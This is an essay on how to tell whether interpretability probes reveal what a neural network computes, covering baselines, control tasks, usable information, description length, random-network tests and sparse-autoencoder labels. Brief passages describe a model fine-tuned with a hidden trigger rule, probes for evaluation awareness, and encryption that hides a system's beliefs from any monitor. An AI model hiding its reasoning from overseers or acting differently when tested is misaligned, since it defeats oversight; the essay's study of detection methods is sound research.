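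The smaller prime factor's remainder on division by 3 is a good choice because the obvious shortcut, adding up the digits of *n*, fails. The digit sum gives the remainder of *n* itself, which shows only whether the two primes have the same remainder. For example, 1,591 (37 × 43) and 1,927 (41 × 47) both leave a remainder of 1, but their smaller prime factors leave 1 and 2 respectively. The experimenter can get the correct labels without factoring *n*, by picking the primes first and multiplying them.

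Multiplying is easy and factoring seems to be hard. Ježil (2025), in *Prime Factorization in Models of PV1*, assumes that no family of polynomial-size circuits can factor even a constant fraction of the products of two *n*-bit primes. This assumption suits neural networks because a trained network is in effect a fixed circuit, and training may have built in information that helps with factoring. The example needs a slightly stronger assumption, because an easy way to find the remainder when *p* is divided by 3 wouldn't obviously reveal the primes. Easy ways to find the remainders for 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on would reveal them, because together those remainders determine *p*.

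If factoring is as hard as that, no network of practical size could factor very large numbers either, and the probe would fail too. The test is useful for problems that the network can solve but the readout can't solve on its own, and these don't have to be hard in any absolute sense. For example, ordinary computers factor 20-digit numbers in well under a second, but nobody expects a weighted sum of the digits to do it.

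Suppose the probe succeeds on new 20-digit numbers and no linear readout from the digits does better than chance. Another participant in the discussion objected that the network might be calculating something else that merely correlates with the answer. This objection is much weaker for a hard problem. If the answer is easy to compute from that other quantity, then computing the other quantity must have been nearly as hard as computing the answer, so the network has still done most of the computation. The probe may have supplied the last step.

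The objection still applies to the label. The network may have no variable for the remainder when *p* is divided by 3. It may have found *p* and stored it in a form from which many properties are easy to read, including this remainder. The result also doesn't show that later layers use the remainder.

A negative result would show even less, because the linear probe can fail even when the network has factored the number. Suppose the network finds *p* and stores it as binary digits. The place values 1, 4, 16 and 64 each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so a number whose only ones are in two of those places leaves 2, and a number whose only ones are in all four leaves 1 again. In general, no weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce this cycle, so the probe would fail.

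### A test on a language model

Järviniemi (2024), in *An experiment on hidden cognition*, tried a more realistic version. Each prompt listed details about a fictional user, such as gender, employment and education, and asked for a short explanation of some topic. Järviniemi fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100,000 examples so that it would include a form of the word "surprise" in its answer whenever the details satisfied a hidden rule. The rule required an employed man to have a doctorate and an unemployed man to be married. For women, it depended on premium membership, a secure connection and age. Järviniemi made the rule complicated so that a linear probe would be unlikely to get very accurate answers unless the model had computed whether the details satisfied it.

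Half of the prompts satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the best linear probe on the model's activations was right 74% of the time. After fine-tuning, a probe at layer 13 was right every time.

Järviniemi's baseline keeps the original network, whereas Aaronson's comparison would remove it. A simple points system can make predictions from the prompt alone. It adds 2 points if the user's age isn't 45 and 1 for a secure connection, subtracts 1 for premium membership and 4 for being a man, and predicts "surprise" at 2 points or more. Given the frequencies Järviniemi reports for each detail, this system is right about 79% of the time. The activations before fine-tuning were therefore a worse source for a linear readout than the prompt itself. The best possible points system might do better than 79%, but none can be perfect, because no weighted sum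 can compute "if employed, a doctorate, otherwise marriage", for the same reason that none can compute "exactly one switch". Fine-tuning therefore made the model compute something that no linear readout could have supplied.

### Objections to the test

Complexity theory mostly describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, but an investigator has one network of fixed size. Aaronson discusses the same difficulty for chess. The hardness theorems concern boards of *n* × *n* squares. Perfect play on the ordinary board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and therefore, strictly speaking, polynomial. He answers that constants are rarely so extreme, so growth rates can serve as explanations until someone shows otherwise.

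With a single network, an investigator can avoid the issue by counting parameters. A linear readout from 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights and a threshold. The investigator can train a readout of similar size on the input and compare the two accuracies. Finite size matters when the readout could store the answers. One chess game is a list of moves short enough to store, and matching a waterfall to that game afterwards adds nothing to the list. But there are about 404 million ten-digit primes, and so about 8 × 10¹⁶ products of two of them, far too many for a few thousand weights to store.

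The investigator also has to decide which inputs the problem covers. Aaronson's example is the question of whether 432,150 is composite (not prime). This is hard for a person if the problem covers large numbers in general, but trivial if it covers only large numbers that end in 0. If every composite number in a test set ends in 0, a probe for "composite" can score very well even if the network does not compute whether numbers are composite. A readout from the input would expose this, because it could use the last digit too.

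A related objection is that the result depends on how the investigator presents *x* to the competing readout. If the two switches are given as separate digits, no weighted sum of them gives "exactly one is on". If the input instead has four entries, one for each setting of the switches, with a 1 in the entry for the current setting, a weighted sum does give the answer. Using the network's own input format partly answers the objection, since the investigator didn't choose it to suit the claim. But that format may be awkward for a small readout, and outperforming a readout that has to use an awkward format is weak evidence. It is fairer to try several standard descriptions of the input, such as characters, words and word counts, and compare the activations with the best of them. Including the answer itself in the description would be cheating, for the reason in Aaronson's footnote.

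Aaronson's claim about waterfalls is also an unproved conjecture, and confidence in such conjectures fell in 2026. Since 1999 many theorists had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables can be true. It states that every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Theorists had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and those now need a different basis. Similarly, a readout that takes little computation may exist even though nobody has found one.

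For very weak readouts, though, some of the limits are theorems. The argument about the two switches needs no conjecture, and neither does the claim that no points system captures Järviniemi's rule. With stronger readouts, the second condition becomes the empirical claim that people have tried to recover the concept from the input with this much computation and failed. One success would refute it, and how confident we should be depends on how hard people have tried. Factoring has had plenty of attention, far more than most concepts in interpretability. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) still treats code-breaking in November 2026 as something that would take a proof of P = NP with an efficient algorithm.

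The remaining philosophical objection is that usefulness to a chess player, or to a researcher with a probe, seems to be a fact about the user and not about the system. This revives Searle's complaint that states are symbols only for whoever treats them as symbols. Chalmers's reply to Searle applies here too, because whether a weighted sum of these activations gives the right answers is an objective matter, whoever checks it.

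The standard for how little computation a mapping must use does come from outside the network. For neural networks, a natural standard is whether a linear probe can read the value, because each layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. The next layer could therefore read the same value in a single step, though it might give that direction no weight.

Aaronson, like Chalmers, relies on unrealised possibilities, because an oracle has to answer correctly even the questions that nobody asks. Anyone who agrees with Bishop that such possibilities aren't part of what a system is will object to this, but it is no drawback for an investigator who wants to predict what a network will do on new inputs.

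### Unused results and easy concepts

A network can pass the test with a result it never uses. After training the "surprise" behaviour into the model, Järviniemi trained it away again, using normal answers whether or not the user's details satisfied the rule. After about 200 examples the behaviour had essentially gone, yet a linear probe could still predict with about 90% accuracy whether the rule applied. After 10,000 examples, accuracy at the best layer averaged about 85% over two runs. Järviniemi's own baseline was 74%, but 79% was available from the prompt, which makes the result less impressive. Järviniemi found the results hard to interpret, but something that tracked the rule did remain after the behaviour it had supported was gone.

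The test also fails to detect concepts that are easy to read from the input. Järviniemi's prompts state the user's gender, and a probe on the model before fine-tuning recovered it with 100% accuracy at several layers. Reading gender directly from the prompt would work just as well, so the comparison gives no evidence that the network computed anything about gender, though the model may well rely on it in its answers. A network may still have a concept that fails the second condition, but decoding that concept provides no evidence of computation.

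Methods that use only the text are often strong competitors to probes. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several monitoring methods on seven tasks. Attention probes, which read a model's activations, were among the methods that scored significantly above chance, but so was TF-IDF, which looks only at the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. When word counts alone can predict a label, a probe's success on that label is weak evidence about what the model has computed.

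An investigator can sometimes get round this by choosing inputs on which the easy route fails. In "the children wave", the word "children" shows that the subject is plural. "The man with the children" and "the children with the man" contain the same words, so a readout that receives only word counts can't tell them apart, although one has a singular subject and the other a plural one. If a linear probe on the activations succeeds on such pairs, something has used word order, which a weighted sum of word counts can't do. This conclusion applies only to the kinds of readout the investigator has compared. A readout that also receives each word's position might handle these pairs easily, so testing against it would require harder sentences.

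### Encrypted computation

So far, the test has been whether there is a readout that takes little computation to run. Encryption shows that such a readout can exist even when nobody can find it.

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute with data that stay encrypted throughout. A toy version works for addition on a dial with the digits 0 to 9. The owner of the data encrypts each digit by adding a secret number, say 7, and keeping only the last digit of the result, so 3 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. Someone who doesn't know the secret can add the encrypted digits to get 1. The owner then subtracts 7 twice, going round the dial, and gets 7, which is 3 + 4. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry announced the first fully homomorphic scheme, which allows arbitrary computations. In his 2011 essay, Aaronson mentions that the output looks like gibberish to the person who computed it, though anyone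 with the key can understand it. He asks what this implies for debates about the meaning of computations.

Jessica Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, takes up that question, crediting Aaronson with the original thought experiment. Suppose a digital computer can be conscious when it runs a certain program. Running that program in encrypted form, with the key nearby, shouldn't remove the consciousness, because the decrypted results are the same as before, perhaps including essays about consciousness. Moving the key a centimetre further away shouldn't matter either, nor should repeating the move until the key is a light year away. Destroying the key at that distance couldn't immediately affect the computer. The result is a mind whose beliefs nobody could work out efficiently, even from a complete description of its present physical state.

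Readers can reject several of these steps, including the assumption about digital consciousness, and the security of the encryption is unproved. But the point about representation requires much weaker assumptions. In a comment on the post, Adele Lopez replaces the conscious mind with a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and draws simple conclusions about them. Suppose the encrypted simulation records whether there is a wall in front of the robot. A decoder with the key built in can read this record with little computation. If working out the robot's conclusions takes a long computation, no decoder can get them from the encrypted starting data with so little computation. The encrypted robot therefore meets both conditions of the test.

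An investigator without the key would see none of this. To train a successful probe on labelled examples, they would have to break the encryption, so if the scheme is secure, the probe would do no better than chance on new examples. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, and we have to count the computation needed to find a mapping separately from the computation needed to run it.

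Whether a piece of gibberish is meaningful under some key depends on the length of the key. Take the four letters QKZB, number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, and decrypt by subtracting the letters of a four-letter key, wrapping from A back to Z. The key XTFX gives TRUE, and FCVJ gives LIES. Exactly one key produces each four-letter message from QKZB, so someone who chooses the key after seeing the letters is choosing the message, with the same freedom as in the box with two lamps.

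A short key doesn't allow this. A key of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so it can turn a given million-bit text into at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. If one of those messages is a million bits of sensible prose, or an accurate record of every wall the robot met, the sense didn't come from the key. Lopez similarly suggests taking into account the length of the decoding map's shortest description. A fast decoder can still fail by this standard, since looking up an entry in a huge table takes hardly any time.

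The researcher who fitted a direction to 4,000 labelled sentences was in the same position as someone choosing a four-letter key for QKZB. Running the readout took little compute, but its weights could be chosen as freely as the letters of the key.

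## How to tell whether a probe reads the answer or computes it

If a probe predicts grammatical number accurately, the network may have encoded number in a form that is easy to read. Or the probe may have received little more than the identity of the words and computed number itself. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, and by Aaronson's criterion, a probe that computes number itself is no evidence about the network. Researchers proposed most of the controls for this problem between 2018 and 2020, for language models much smaller than today's, and later work has adapted them.

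### Training a probe

The network's weights stay fixed while a researcher trains a probe on its activations, but several other choices affect what the result means.

The usual alternative to a linear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more layers of hidden units. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) gives the standard argument for linear probes, that a simple probe is less likely to learn the task itself, though it still might. The standard objection is that nobody trains networks to make information linearly readable, so a linear probe may miss information the network contains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed.

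The researcher also chooses which layer and which part of the prompt to probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as real use. At the last token of the prompt, the probe worked in the middle and later layers of five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it was near chance in all but the first few layers, so the paper also reports scores averaged over the whole prompt.

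More training examples let a probe memorise more. A general rule usually takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of special cases, so it helps to train the same probe on all the data, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it.

The test data should differ from the training data in whatever the probe could have memorised. If the same nouns appear in both, a probe for grammatical number can memorise which nouns are plural. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, prevented this by making sure that the words carrying the property in the training sentences didn't appear in the test sentences. A probe can also memorise things other than words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a probe that identified which of five hidden concepts researchers had trained into a model. The data came from 20 fine-tuned models, four per concept, and examples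 from every model appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could have learned to recognise the individual models, as the paper acknowledges. Testing the probe only on models it hadn't been trained on would have ruled this out.

Finally, the probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. The weakest baseline is always guessing the most common label. For tasks that label single words, guessing each word's most common label is a better baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares its direction with the best of several random directions, which shows how well a direction can do by chance on a limited sample.

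### Why a perfect probe would be useless

The rule that an activation never carries more information about a concept than the input does is called the data-processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that it normally doesn't carry less either. They assume that no two sentences ever produce exactly the same activation, which is almost certain when activations are long lists of real numbers. Some function *g* then recovers the sentence *x* from its activation *h*, and for any concept *c*,

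I(*c*; *x*) ≥ I(*c*; *h*) ≥ I(*c*; *g*(*h*)) = I(*c*; *x*).

The network gives different sentences different activations, so the activations contain as much information about the answer as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore get the same result from either one. It would also get that result from a network with random weights, which distinguishes sentences just as reliably.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that if probing means measuring how much information the activations contain, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. Under that definition, finding linguistic structure is no different from learning the task. But they also point out that such a measurement describes language rather than the network, because it shows only how far a sentence determines the labels.

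Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They trained MLPs to predict parts of speech in 11 languages from the activations of a multilingual BERT and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. BERT's activations must contain at least as much information, since they determine the word. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, compared with 0.23 for fastText. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, and suggest that future work should study directly how easy information is to extract. With limited data, a probe's score always depends partly on that ease, even when the researcher is trying to measure only how much information there is.

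### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition that does this. The investigator first fixes a class 𝒱 of allowed readouts, each of which takes *x* and gives a probability for every possible label. If a readout *f* gives the correct label *y* a probability of *f*[*x*](*y*), it pays a cost of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) bits. That is 0 bits for a correct forecast made with certainty and 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. The remaining uncertainty, H𝒱(*Y*|*X*), is the lowest average cost that any readout in the class can achieve. Usable information is the reduction in cost from seeing *X*:

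I𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H𝒱(*Y*|∅) − H𝒱(*Y*|*X*),

where ∅ means that the readout sees nothing. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, computation can create usable information. One of Xu and colleagues' examples is decryption, which adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes a message far easier to use.

The definition gives a clear answer for parity. Let *x* be *n* ≥ 2 fair coin flips written as 0s and 1s, and let *y* be 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. The allowed readouts compute a weighted sum *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b* and assign probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) to *y* = 1.

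Without seeing *x*, the best forecast is 50%, which has a loss of 1 bit. Seeing *x* doesn't help a linear readout. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the average loss in the direction of *w*ᵢ is proportional to the average of (½ − *y*)*x*ᵢ. This average is zero because each coin flip is independent of the parity of all of them. The average loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, so any point where it is flat in every direction is a minimum. The best linear readout therefore forecasts 50% for every input, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

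Now suppose a layer has computed the parity and stored it in one activation. A readout with a large weight on that activation can assign the correct answer a probability as close to 100% as we like. The remaining loss falls to 0, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Ordinary mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer, so it doesn't reflect what the layer did.

A probe's accuracy can be above chance even when the usable information is zero. With two flips, the rule "odd if there is at least one 1" is right in three cases out of four. But if a forecaster leaned towards that rule, its loss would rise more on the fourth case than it fell on the other three combined, so the usable information is zero. With 20 flips, a threshold on the number of 1s can still be right about 59% of the time. It is therefore worth reporting a probe's average loss as well as its accuracy.

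The result depends on which class of readouts is allowed. Suppose the readout may have *n* hidden units, and unit *k* switches on when at least *k* of the flips are 1. Adding the first unit, subtracting the second, adding the third and so on gives the parity, just as subtracting one lamp from the other did in the rewired box. For this larger class, the raw flips already contain 1 usable bit, and the layer that computed parity adds no usable information. The investigator should therefore choose the class before seeing the results and give a reason for the choice. A larger class also needs more data, because Xu and colleagues' guarantee on the accuracy of an estimate weakens as the class grows.

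*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, the information usable beyond some other variable. If that variable is the raw input, the measure captures what a layer makes readable that wasn't readable from the input. In the parity example, a linear readout has a loss of 1 bit when given only the flips and 0 when also given the layer, so the layer contributes 1 bit.

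*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) applied usable information to 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, measuring how well linear probes could predict each feature's value from each earlier layer. Features for colours, sky and lines were readable in early layers, but those for whiskers and insect legs became readable only near the end. The method assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy to read linearly as it can. If a layer stores a feature in a form that a later layer needs but a linear probe can't easily read, the method will overestimate the feature's complexity.

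### Random labels

An investigator can measure usable information once the class of probes is fixed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test what a given class of probes can do without help from the network. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the matching control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. For example, every "cat" might be labelled a verb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

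| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but 21.6 points better at memorising nonsense labels, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably help. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from word identities, which are easier to read there.

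Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that memorising is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't be penalised for it. They also note that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective method tested, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The activations usually do contain the information needed to predict the random labels, contrary to what the selectivity measure assumes, because each label depends only on the word and the activations usually identify the word.

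Even high selectivity doesn't show that the layer under study contributed the property a probe reads. Selectivity is still a standard control, and according to the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But Hewitt and Liang also found high selectivity in a network whose layers had random weights and received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe on this network reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6, and much of what it read must have been in the word vectors already.

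Recent papers have adapted the control to other things that a probe could memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes in the main results scored higher than the shuffled control. The average margin was 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and slightly smaller, at 0.263, on Qwen 2.5 7B.

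*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) assigns random labels to pairs or triples of words when the real task depends on pairs or triples. It also applies the subtraction to a measure of how closely the directions a probe finds line up with the geometry of the model's training loss, rather than to accuracy.

### Charging the probe for its complexity

Hewitt and Liang had to choose the size of the probe by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead combine accuracy and effort in a single number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Alice has to send only what the probe fails to predict. But Bob needs the probe too, so the bits needed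 to send it also count.

In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of *t*₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ *K* bits each if there are *K* possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses its forecasts to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

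*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first block has 100. If the probe then knows the rule and gives each remaining label a probability of 99%, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. If the labels are coin flips, no probe can bring the average total below 1,000 bits. The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits Alice needs to specify the probe's weights to the required precision, just as we counted the length of the key in the encryption example.

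Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large MLP. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the online code was still longer for the random labels (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). On the first layer above the word vectors, the lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten probe designs, comparing accuracies on the word vectors gave the wrong result in eight, while comparing description lengths gave the right result in all ten.

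They also compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. For parts of speech, accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The variational and online codes usually gave the same ranking of the two networks, except on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), but the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65).

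Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that the variational code length depends on a prior, which is an assumption made in advance about which weights are likely. An investigator could choose the prior to get a preferred result. They prefer to plot the best accuracy that probes achieve at each level of complexity, which shows the whole trade-off between the two. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels.

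Their results also show that aiming only for simple probes can favour representations that contain no knowledge of grammar. A one-hot encoding, for example, represents a word by a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's place and 0s everywhere else. On simple tasks such as labelling parts of speech, the simplest probes did better with one-hot encodings, and even with random vectors, than with BERT. These encodings make each word easy to identify, and most words have one usual part of speech. BERT's advantage became large only when the probe had to work out the full grammatical structure of a sentence. When a baseline does surprisingly well, the best response is often to choose a harder concept.

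### The same probe on an untrained network

Training the same probe on the raw input tests whether the network did useful computation, while training it on an untrained copy of the network tests whether that computation required training. Even a random layer can do useful computation. If we feed the two switches from the earlier example into a layer of a few dozen random non-linear units, a weighted sum of the units can almost always indicate whether exactly one switch is on, which no weighted sum of the switches can do. The probe's advantage over the raw input in this case correctly shows that the layer did some computation, even though it was never trained.

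In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained MLP probes to predict parts of speech and a more detailed set of grammatical categories with over 1,000 labels. With all the labelled data, probes on an untrained, randomly initialized recurrent network were only 3 percentage points behind those on the best trained model for parts of speech and 8 points behind for the detailed categories. With 1% of the data, probes on the untrained network did worse than guessing each word's most common label, and worse than the probes on every trained model.

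Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on the random network were identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations went with which labels. They tested this by training probes to predict a nearby word, and the probes were more accurate on the random network than on any trained one. Random layers mix words together without discarding much, so a probe with enough data can recover them.

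The effect also appears in larger models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, through training. One task was to predict the next word in sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", where the answer is "Anna". A linear probe was already 92.8% accurate before the model was trained. Anyone who had probed only the trained model could easily have credited training with almost all of that accuracy.

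Some controls that use randomisation are less demanding than this one. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) replaces the activations with randomised ones and treats a sharp fall in accuracy as a sign that the probe relies on information in the activations. But if the replacements are unrelated to the input, even a probe powerful enough to compute the answer itself will fail on new examples, because it has no information about the input. The paper's other control, which is more informative, compresses the activations to fewer and fewer dimensions, leaving the probe fewer parameters, and tests whether it remains accurate.

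### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the data with methods that were standard at the time. They found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because they had tested a very large number of places without correcting for chance matches.

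*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its first demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Many summary measures of the activations correlated significantly with the labels at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen.

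The standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't a statistical accident. A random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, and averaging activations over a sentence preserves some information about which words it contained. The probe can learn from examples which of these averages go with good reviews, so it can decode sentiment from a network that has learned nothing about sentiment.

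The paper's remedy is to change what the result has to beat. The investigator applies the whole method to *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p* means that random networks rarely score as well. The score can be a probe's accuracy or a measure of how well some other kind of explanation fits.

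The paper applied it to three published kinds of result, with 20 random networks each time.

- **Sentiment.** The data were 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show a growing advantage.
- **Parts of speech.** The data were 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers passed the test, and their advantage was much smaller than it had looked against a baseline of guessing the commonest label.
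- **Geography.** Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m as it processed their names. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, which already contained a good deal of geographical information. The last layers of the trained model still clearly beat them.

Some findings therefore disappear under this test, some shrink and some hold up. But the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network fails at the 5% threshold if even one random network does as well by chance. Twenty networks are also too few to correct for testing many layers. For 12 layers, the simplest correction requires a *p* below about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks. That is practical for a small model and a linear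 probe, but much less so for a large model.

The investigator also has to decide which parts of the network to randomise. Randomising only the layers after the word vectors, as in the geography test, shows what those layers learned to add, while randomising everything shows what training as a whole added. The paper also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks. It calls the test a low bar, because beating random networks doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

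### Information the network doesn't need

A result can pass all these controls even if the network doesn't use the concept. Ravichander and colleagues showed this with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense, the concept being tested, couldn't help with any answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

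They then probed both sets for tense, using new sentences in which tense varied. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.79% of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.93% when it had varied, where chance was 50%. The gap was at most 2 points for all four types they tried. The results for the grammatical number of the subject and object were similar.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which the networks took from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63% for networks trained on the full data. It was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

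They also built an artificial task in which the network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at a random position after the first letter, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information the task doesn't require.

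A concept can also become decodable before the model acts on it. *Learning to Read Out* tracked subject–verb agreement during Pythia-6.9B's training and found that a probe became highly accurate before the model reliably preferred the right verb. To find out whether later layers depend on the information a probe finds, one has to change or erase that information and see whether the model's verb preference changes.

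## Checking the labels on learned features and attribution scores

In probing, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for activations that match it. Sparse autoencoders and most attribution methods first produce a direction or a number, which a person or a language model then labels. Putnam also labeled the states of his rock after he had seen them. A label chosen this way already fits the examples that suggested it, so those examples can't also be evidence for it.

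### From activations to a description

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation *x* as a sum of directions from its dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ.

Here *d*ᵢ is a direction, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly it is active, which is never negative, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to make the following cost as small as possible, where *x̂* is the approximation:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*).

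The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. For example, the activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 7, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 5. Both sums are exact, so the second sum has the lower loss. If many activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can lower its loss by giving that direction its own dictionary entry.

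This training loss has no term for concepts or for what later layers do with the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations.

There are so many directions that people usually have a language model name them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the network on 10 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they give 40 short passages to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens highlighted and their strengths listed, and ask for a description. One feature was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly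 circle back", and Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

The label depends on which passages the model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that a model given only the passages with the strongest activations tends to write a concise label that fits those passages but misses the rest. Using passages from every level of activation can make the label too broad to mean much.

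### Labels that fit only the top examples

One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The label fits strong activations better than weak ones. Only 25% of the tokens are Arabic where the feature is barely active, compared with 98% above a strength of 5, so someone who looked only at the top examples would think the label almost perfect. Bricken and colleagues point out that strong activations also affect the output most, so counting the errors among weak activations overstates their importance.

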